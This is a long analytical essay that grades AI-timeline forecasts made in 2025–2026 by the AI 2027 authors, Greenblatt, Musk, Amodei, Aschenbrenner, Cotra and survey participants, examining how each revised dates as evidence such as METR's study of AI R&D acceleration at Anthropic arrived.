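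Kokotajlo's use of "impressiveness" could be called a moved marker because it isn't a measurement. He hadn't written down what an AI with Opus 4.6's time horizon should be able to do, so nobody can check whether the model did more. He also counted the model twice, through its METR score and through his impression of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo have also tended to move their requirements in the same direction as their dates. Lifland raised his from ten years to 125 while his dates were getting later, and Kokotajlo lowered his while his dates were getting earlier.

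Kokotajlo probably made the change because he learned something, and this evidence is too weak to accuse him of bad faith. He disclosed the change and its reason, and by the rough calculation above it accounts for only about a quarter of his revision. But a forecaster who can adjust both the measurement and the pass mark has a lot of freedom. He could have limited that freedom by listing the jobs that an AI with a one-year horizon should be able to do.

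### Uplift and revenue join the time horizon

By August the authors trusted the time horizon less. They didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend was superexponential, and the answer could move the date by years. METR had made much the same complaint in February, in the research note introducing its simpler model, and had suggested that direct estimates of uplift would narrow the uncertainty.

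The forecasters now gave most weight to coding uplift at the leading companies, the trend Kokotajlo had said in December he would prefer. The method extrapolates uplift minus 1. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only the part AI adds.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the added part doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

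| | Aug 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jun 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2028 | May 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part added by AI | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Uplift | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 20 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's median was six months earlier, partly because each doubling takes less time in the full model as AI takes over more of the work.

This method is much less sensitive to the pass mark than the old one. The full model's central estimate for an automated coder is an uplift of 32, and using that instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. It is very sensitive, however, to how much AI helps today:

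| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's later study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's later study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | Autumn 2027 |

The five-month doubling time is also shaky. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower. According to the AI Futures Project's footnote, the first survey figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric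 mean, so some of the rise may come from comparing different statistics for different people.

The authors argued that overestimates by staff wouldn't matter much unless the exaggeration was growing. That is true only if staff exaggerate the added part (the uplift minus 1) by a constant factor. If they instead overstate the whole uplift by a constant factor, AI helps less today than they think, but its help is growing faster. For example, if the true uplifts were 1.125 and 3.6, which are 10% below the reported 1.25 and 4, the added part would have grown about 21-fold instead of 12-fold.

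The third measure was revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The authors extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. To allow for other influences on revenue, such as profit margins, they assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

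All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo said he was "struck" that they had done so "independently". He had been similarly reassured in 2022, when his model agreed with a story he had written using an earlier version of his timelines. The August agreement is somewhat better evidence, because he guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, though all the guesses were his own. The authors admitted that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift figures.

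The three authors' forecasts differed much more than the results of the three methods. Brendan Halstead, who published a forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029 for an automated coder, between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader pointed out that the two men's forecasts hadn't converged even as Kokotajlo's dates approached. One of the authors replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst".

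Another reader asked whether OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra had affected the forecast. An author said it hadn't, because the forecasting model already includes a steady series of better AIs. This is the right way to treat a single release, though it is somewhat inconsistent with Kokotajlo changing his requirement in April because of Opus 4.6.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the August update, the authors described their dates as only slightly earlier. Twelve weeks later, they published a post subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Their largest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

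Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the improvement came from AI. They saw staff surveys, scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

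METR's researchers estimated an overall speed-up of about 2x, and said they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had contributed a lot in late 2025. They saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

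Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR reached its own conclusions, but from data that Anthropic chose to provide. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it an obvious interest in appearing to improve quickly.

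The published part leaves considerable room for doubt. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

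### From a speed-up of 1.7 to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Their figure can be reconstructed by starting with progress at 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9, and taking 80% of that increase, which is about 0.7.

This is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Computing power for experiments also limits research, so AI has to multiply researchers' output by considerably more than 1.7 to speed up progress that much.

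Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the team's August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Greenblatt was also surprised. According to Zvi, he had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 during 2026.

The authors said that a 1.7-fold overall speed-up put reality five months ahead of AI 2027, but the size of the lead depends on how that figure is converted into a speed-up in algorithmic progress. The scenario's rule of thumb is that better algorithms account for half of progress, so algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast to produce a 1.7-fold overall speed-up. The scenario reaches that level around the turn of 2027, which would make the lead only a month or two. Either lead is a marked change from February, when uplift was the prediction furthest behind schedule.

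They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
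| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of these six opinions start from the same Anthropic data, so they aren't independent. Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can produce runaway progress. But the authors included a method that missed 2027, so they didn't simply pick the evidence that suited them. They thought its exponential trend was probably too cautious, but also thought staff might be exaggerating.

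The last method simulates thousands of futures and discards those in which AI wasn't speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The remaining runs had a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the median later, because the speed-up had been growing more slowly in runs that had already reached 1.2 by then.

Filtering is a standard way to apply Bayes' rule, but it treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose METR were ten times as likely to report such an estimate if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 than if it was lower. Someone who had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance should then raise that to about 29%. To reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely. To be confident in a speed-up of 1.7, the forecasters therefore had to consider METR's estimate very reliable, have other evidence for that speed-up, or conclude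 that their 4% had been badly wrong.

They concluded that something was wrong with the model and looked for the mistake, but reached no firm answer. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. Their overall forecast was less extreme than the filtered one. They all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

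### Replies to the November update

Zvi thought the authors had moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and said he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, none had arrived by the end of 2028. He also thought people making large revisions in November should have made them months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying that AI was speeding up their work, and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR's report.

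If he is right, the authors had again reacted too slowly. But they had some excuse for waiting, because companies have reasons to exaggerate and METR's 2025 trial had shown that programmers can believe AI is helping them while it slows them down.

Naam made the opposite objection. He calculated that AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI with 80% success, after a generous adjustment for unclear assignments, and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were more than 30 times longer. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He noted that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

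The catching-up explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all companies together. Even if AI does only short tasks, it may still affect research, because 16-minute jobs can add up. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and seldom makes important contributions by itself. So AI could in principle speed up research a lot and still be far from meeting the November forecast, which requires it to replace a researcher.

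Reasoning models are another possible explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of these models. But they can't explain much of METR's result, because the first reasoning models appeared in 2024 and METR's comparison period ran until October 2025.

The lack of public evidence bothered people on both sides. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was alarmed by the findings, saying that the debate needed far more concrete evidence of better quality.

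### What would count as a miss

In August the authors announced that their dates would now assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They admitted that they had been unclear about this before. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but they had hardly thought about it, and some of them had assumed there would be none.

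This makes the August dates harder to compare with earlier ones. An author who stopped allowing for government intervention would get an earlier date without changing any belief about AI. The authors didn't say how much of anyone's revision came from this.

In November the forecast assumed only "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a looser condition than the one in August. The difference matters because companies had already slowed down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. Taken literally, the August condition had failed before August ended, so no later result could count against the August forecast.

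The November version is more reasonable, but "substantial" should be defined with a number. One could add up the time the leading company loses to deliberate pauses and extend the deadline by that much. If it loses ten weeks during 2027, for example, the deadline for a superhuman AI researcher would move to mid-March 2028. Pauses at other companies shouldn't extend the deadline.

On this reading, an international agreement that stopped large training runs for most of 2027 would void the forecast. A failed training run, a chip shortage or a research problem that proved harder than expected would not void it. Neither would a war over Taiwan, which would delay AI without anyone choosing to slow it down. If the companies keep training better models with only short interruptions and the leading company still wants its human researchers at the end of the year, the authors were wrong about the more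 likely outcome.

So far the interruptions have been short. Zvi's *AI #195* records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all recently released new models by 19 November. His *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing AI development soon afterwards, and that OpenAI suggested a way to measure progress for that purpose. Neither amounts to a slowdown. The forecasters want one, however, and called for an industry-wide pause in the same post. They could therefore end up using a modest slowdown they had campaigned for to excuse a missed forecast, and they would be more believable if they said now how large a slowdown would have to be to count.

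### The later and earlier moves compared

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier at least as fast as they had moved them later. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median about two and a half years later over the nine months to January 2026. He then moved his automated-coder date two years earlier between December and August, before the November revision. Lifland moved his date for a superhuman AI researcher about three years earlier in 12 weeks. He now gives at least a 35% chance of AGI before 2028, a well earlier forecast than when AI 2027 came out, when his median was 2031.

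The later dates came mostly from correcting mistakes in the April 2025 model, while the earlier ones came mostly from new evidence about AI. The December model had moved dates later in large part because the AI Futures Project expected less help from AI before it fully automates coding, but METR reported that this help was surprisingly high. The project was still right to fix the bug that had inflated its April estimate of this help, even though its December estimate seems to have been too low.

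They had also prepared better for this evidence. Kokotajlo's December list had covered time horizons, revenue and uplift. In August the team published a model that assigned a probability to the result they saw in November. That forecast was much closer to a fair test than anything in the 2025 text, and it shows that the November result should have surprised them.

It is harder to judge whether the forecasters moved their dates by the right amount. Kokotajlo moved his later four times in a row, then earlier three times in a row. Runs like these suggest that he tends to move too little at first, as does the fact that he predicted the April move. But his dates are now back near where they began, and he has reversed most of what he concluded in 2025, which looks more like overreaction. He could have made both mistakes, and seven revisions are too few to tell which was larger.

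The authors were not entirely consistent about which evidence they trusted. In December 2025 they used METR's trial to cast doubt on what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity. In August Kokotajlo used staff surveys to help set the growth rate and treated METR's measured 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. This was reasonable because METR itself thought its figures were too low, but the change helped make his date earlier.

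Lifland has at least made large revisions in both directions in response to METR's findings. He moved his AGI date two years later in July 2025, partly because of a trial with 16 programmers, and moved his dates sharply earlier after a study of one company. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of the speed-up. If Anthropic estimates AI's contribution at closer to 1.3 than 1.7, Lifland would have to move his dates later again to be consistent.

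## Other forecasters whose early dates came due in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish many dated claims and grade many of them, so their misses are easy to find. Most others who predict AGI soon leave much less to check. In *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, Jessica Taylor marked twelve predictions about 2025 by researchers, executives and commentators. One came true, one was partly right, nine overestimated AI, and one, Taylor's own, underestimated it. One forecaster had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Another had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year.

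Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, made the one correct prediction. He said no single system would complete more than four of the hard tasks he had proposed to the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the coming year tend to expect striking progress. So the list doesn't show how often forecasters in general are wrong, but it's a reasonable guide to the predictions that get quoted.

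### Musk's deadlines

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has named a new deadline roughly every year. The table combines Taylor's list with Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.

| When he said it | What AI would be | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "Smarter than any one human" | Probably around the end of 2025 |
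| 2025 | Smarter than any human at anything | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or end of 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Better than people in "all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 "at the latest" |

Taylor marked the first claim "mostly false" and added that it is hard to grade because AI is far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

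Musk's timeline shrank between 2017, when he expected AI to outperform people at everything around 2030 to 2040, and 2024. Since then his target has moved two or three years later. The time left until that target has hardly changed, from 20 months in April 2024 to 16 months in August 2026. Free Press Journal describes his timeline as shrinking, which was true only until 2024.

A forecaster who gives AGI the same chance every year can consistently keep predicting it the same number of years away. Musk ruled that out when he said "for sure". Taken literally, that meant a 100% chance of AI arriving by the end of 2026, with no probability left for later years, yet by January 2026 he was allowing for 2027. Either he had learned something that made him less certain, which he should have explained, or he had never meant "for sure" literally.

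Marcus accuses Musk of quietly pushing the date back, and says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and never got a reply. Marcus is right about the dates, but the milestone has also changed. "Anything digital" leaves out physical work, though "smarter than any one human" arguably never covered it either. A grader would have to treat each of Musk's statements as a separate forecast, and only the first has clearly failed so far.

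### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

Anthropic published something closer to an official forecast. In a blog post about the AI policy recommendations it sent the White House in March 2025, the company wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this expectation to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Greenblatt compared versions of Anthropic's forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Amodei had written in his essay only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. Anthropic wrote in its submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have also made similar predictions. Greenblatt treated the forecast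 as a roughly 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works on its own for days or weeks. His definition also includes a company being able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Greenblatt turned this into three abilities that someone could check:

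- doing all or virtually all of AI research and development without people
- doing virtually all the remote research work of a typical company or laboratory, in most scientific fields
- doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

If AI plainly couldn't do these things by the start of July 2027, he would call the forecast false. He gave it a 6% chance of coming true. He also asked its supporters to admit they were wrong if it failed, and regretted that Anthropic had named so few intermediate milestones.

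If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the deadline, that will favour his 6% over Anthropic's supposed 50% by 94 to 50, or a bit less than two to one. Its arrival would favour Anthropic's forecast by more than eight to one. A miss in 2027 should therefore reduce Anthropic's credibility somewhat, but much less than its critics will probably say.

The evidence so far is uneven. Amodei's first two examples of what powerful AI could do were proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Zvi's *AI #196* reports the proof with some awe but also says that AIs are still remarkably bad at writing. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research work, under human supervision.

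In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the trends in computing power and ability held for "only a year or two longer", which means until mid-2027 to mid-2028. That is about a year later than the date in the March 2025 blog post. But Taylor's list also includes a 2025 statement in which he called powerful AI "quite likely" within two or three years, and compared with that statement his date had barely moved. Because he has given so many versions of his date, it is hard to tell whether he has changed it.

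### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's best-known short-term forecast is easier to grade. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, so by September at the latest, and that it might be writing essentially all the code in twelve months.

Taylor marked the first part "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. That reason is slightly odd, since "90 percent of the code" most naturally means lines. A simpler reason is that Amodei didn't limit the claim to Anthropic, and nobody has suggested that AI was writing 90% of the world's code by that September.

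In October 2025 he told an audience at a Salesforce conference that the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with. He was narrowing the claim after its deadline had passed. Even the narrower claim is doubtful, because Anthropic later reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. "More than 80%" could include 90%, but Anthropic would probably have announced 90% if it could. It may have counted differently in October, for example by including throwaway scripts.

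By June 2026, Amodei was writing that AI produced "most of the code at major AI companies". This claim was more careful and weaker than either half of his original forecast.

None of this has much bearing on his date for powerful AI. Greenblatt noted that in autumn 2025 AI was probably writing more than half of the code Anthropic's programmers committed, yet they reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster. A company could have AI write all its code and still need nearly all its programmers.

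### Greenblatt's forecast for 2026

Since Anthropic hadn't published milestones, Greenblatt wrote some for it. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, which left 27 months of the scenario to go. He compressed those into the 17 months before March 2027, about 60% of their original length.

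| Date | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering |

Greenblatt himself expected AI to reach the table's March level in December 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast. He also stated how different results would change his forecast, which AI 2027 had not done in April 2025. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later. If June 2026 matched the table, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to 15% and put his median at the start of 2031.

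He called this an aggressive update, but it changes the odds by a factor of less than three. That seems small for a result that would have required progress three or four times as fast as he expected. He may have built some under-reaction into his rule before any evidence came in.

AI progress was then faster than he had forecast on at least one measure. He had extrapolated METR's trend to predict a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, though it warns that its tasks can't measure such long horizons reliably.

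METR's October study of Anthropic suggests a larger error. Greenblatt had written that engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. The AI Futures Project concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by 70%. Taken at face value, the two statements imply that Anthropic's engineers were working ten times as fast, far above Greenblatt's 1.75 and above even the figure in the table's September row.

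I wouldn't take that calculation at face value. AI may help research in ways other than engineering, and Naam's estimate that AI could reliably do only 16-minute tasks inside OpenAI is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. Either Greenblatt's conversion was wrong, METR's estimate is too high, or Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was much too slow.

Over the longer period he revised his dates in both directions, as did Kokotajlo, whom he had helped persuade in August 2025. In the summer of 2025 he moved his dates further into the future, then in 2026 he admitted that he had underestimated AI on easily checked software tasks. Each time he gave reasons specific enough for a reader to dispute.

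### Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The Free Press also quotes him predicting that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and be smarter than "you or I" by the end of the decade.

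Several people have graded Aschenbrenner's essay, some with substantial help from AI. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) says that AI probably wrote more than 30% of its text, and a March 2026 evaluation by Jamie Harris also relied heavily on Claude. An earlier audit by Nathan Delisle checked the essay's arithmetic on computing power. Aschenbrenner had expected better chips and better algorithms together to multiply AI's effective computing power by about ten every year. According to the scorecard, Delisle found this pace "roughly supported", with individual models above or below the predicted trend by up to a factor of three, which is about six months of progress at that pace.

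Aschenbrenner did best on the industrial build-up. He argued that only natural gas could power the largest data centres, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a single site. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article that credits him with several more successes, including predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget. The article lists what he got right, so it isn't a full grading of his predictions.

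The two-year scorecard marks one prediction as wrong, namely that freely downloadable models would fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret. It puts the best downloadable models three to six months behind the leading models. A reader replied that the gap was much larger.

Aschenbrenner estimated that a single big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. He got this date by extending OpenAI's early growth, a method he called naive. In spring 2026 the forecast looked badly wrong. Harris's most generous figure in March was $60 billion, and other reports that spring put OpenAI and Anthropic at about $45 billion combined. By August, however, Reuters was reporting more than $65 billion for Anthropic alone, and The Business Times more than $40 billion for OpenAI.

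The two companies together passed $100 billion almost exactly on time, but Aschenbrenner's forecast was about one company. In late November, Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* gave figures that imply about $80 billion for Anthropic. On that evidence, he was still wrong five months after his date, though by much less than it had seemed in March.

By then he was better known as an investor. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year. That November he wrote to his investors, "Many of our predictions — which seemed like science fiction two years ago — came true," and added that "we also learned how wrong we could be", according to Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*.

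He admitted mistakes about markets and risk, not about AI. The fund's results don't show when AGI will arrive, since shares in chip suppliers can soar or crash whether it comes in 2027 or 2040.

The same letter gives new dates. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports that Aschenbrenner expects Claude to do 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027, and expects "a civilization of alien geniuses" by 2028 unless regulators forbid it. Dina (2026) also reports the 2028 date in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He has therefore become more definite since 2024 without moving his dates later. His original deadline for AGI is the end of 2027, so he hasn't yet had to explain missing it.

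He did allow for a slowdown more carefully than AI 2027. He forecast that Anthropic's revenue could reach $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under "heavy" restrictions, so readers can check his forecast in either case. But he has strong financial and personal reasons to believe in the company, since it is one of his fund's largest investments and his wife is Amodei's chief of staff.

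### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Famous forecasters are a poor sample, for the reason Taylor gives. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked a larger group to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027.

The 421 participants came mostly through X and the AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Their views were much closer to Kokotajlo's than the general public's are.

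| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
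| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median was too high on only one of the five benchmarks, the same one that AI 2027 got wrong. It was too low on two and nearly exact on the other two. The FrontierMath result makes the group look somewhat better at forecasting than it was, because OpenAI announced a model that scored 24% while the survey was still open, and people who answered late knew this.

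The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because the survey gave a starting figure based on old data for OpenAI. The correct figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, but the companies' revenue grew almost fivefold.

Participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models posed. Their median answers were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. On average squared error, the usual measure, the median answers did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to say much about the participants' skill.

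The people who expected human-level AI before 2030 forecast higher benchmark results than the rest, but were about as accurate overall. The group with later dates was very slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore couldn't show which group was right about AGI.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports on a November 2026 debate between Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but for 2027 he expects AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He gives about a 20% chance of AI that outperforms every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is just over 50%, the absence of such an AI at the start of 2029 will favour Erdil's forecast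 by only about 8 to 5, because Erdil gave that outcome about an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%.

### Cotra grades herself

Ajeya Cotra, whose model was the source of Kokotajlo's 2029 date, came third in the survey. When she graded her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had predicted would be $17 billion.

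At first she thought she had misread the revenue question as asking for total sales during 2025. Those sales came to about $17 billion, so on that reading her worst miss would have been a nearly perfect forecast. But she realised that she must have reached her answer by multiplying the survey's starting figure, so she counted it as a miss. The starting figure was outdated, which is a better explanation for the error, but applying her multiple of almost four to $6.4 billion instead gives about $24 billion, which is still too low.

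In January 2026 she published ten more predictions, pairing a task she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year with a harder one she gave about 20%. She scored them early, in August, with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Field | Easier task | By August | Harder task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
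| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent one, or a text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguable |

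Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table alone doesn't establish this, because her probabilities imply five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at an even rate, and she had between two and four. Her impression came largely from mathematics, where AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. By early March, her median forecast of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year had also seemed clearly too low to her.

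She was fairly strict about the wording, and rejected one AI model's suggestion that an AI had probably already organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone reporting it. She was more generous about the mathematics paper, calling the prediction beaten "in spirit" although readers doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to publish them.

She had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. In August she saw no need to raise such figures automatically, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI. This is a sound reason, but it also means that if AI starts mastering such tasks later than she predicted, she shouldn't treat the delay as strong evidence for a later date.

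### What the forecasters did when their dates approached

| Forecaster | Early claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | New deadlines, now 2027 or 2028 |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Said it had come true inside Anthropic |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Powerful AI by early 2027 | Amodei's later range runs to mid-2028 |
| Aschenbrenner | AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" | Says many predictions came true; expects superintelligence in 2028 |
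| Greenblatt | 25% chance of automated AI research by the start of 2029 | Revised it with reasons |
| Cotra | Benchmarks, risk ratings, revenue and public concern in 2025 | Graded herself and made new forecasts |

AI 2027 has much more in common with Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasting than with the executives'. The forecasters in this group also know one another's work well, which probably helps explain why they share good habits. Greenblatt thanked Cotra, as well as Kokotajlo and Lifland from AI 2027, for comments or discussion on his post about Anthropic.

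All six claims in the table pass the first of the five questions, since each forecaster made them in advance. They differ more on the second question. Cotra and Greenblatt wrote claims that someone else could grade, while Musk changed the milestone along with the date and Amodei narrowed his claim about code after the deadline. Cotra's record contains more admitted errors than Musk's because she made claims precise enough to fail clearly and then checked them.

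On the third and fourth questions, only Greenblatt said beforehand how far particular results would shift his forecast. Musk was right to move his date later after his first deadline passed, but he gave no probabilities, so no one can work out how far he should have moved it. Aschenbrenner was also right to become more confident about AI after a year in which spending and revenue grew enormously, though neither proves that AI can do a researcher's job.

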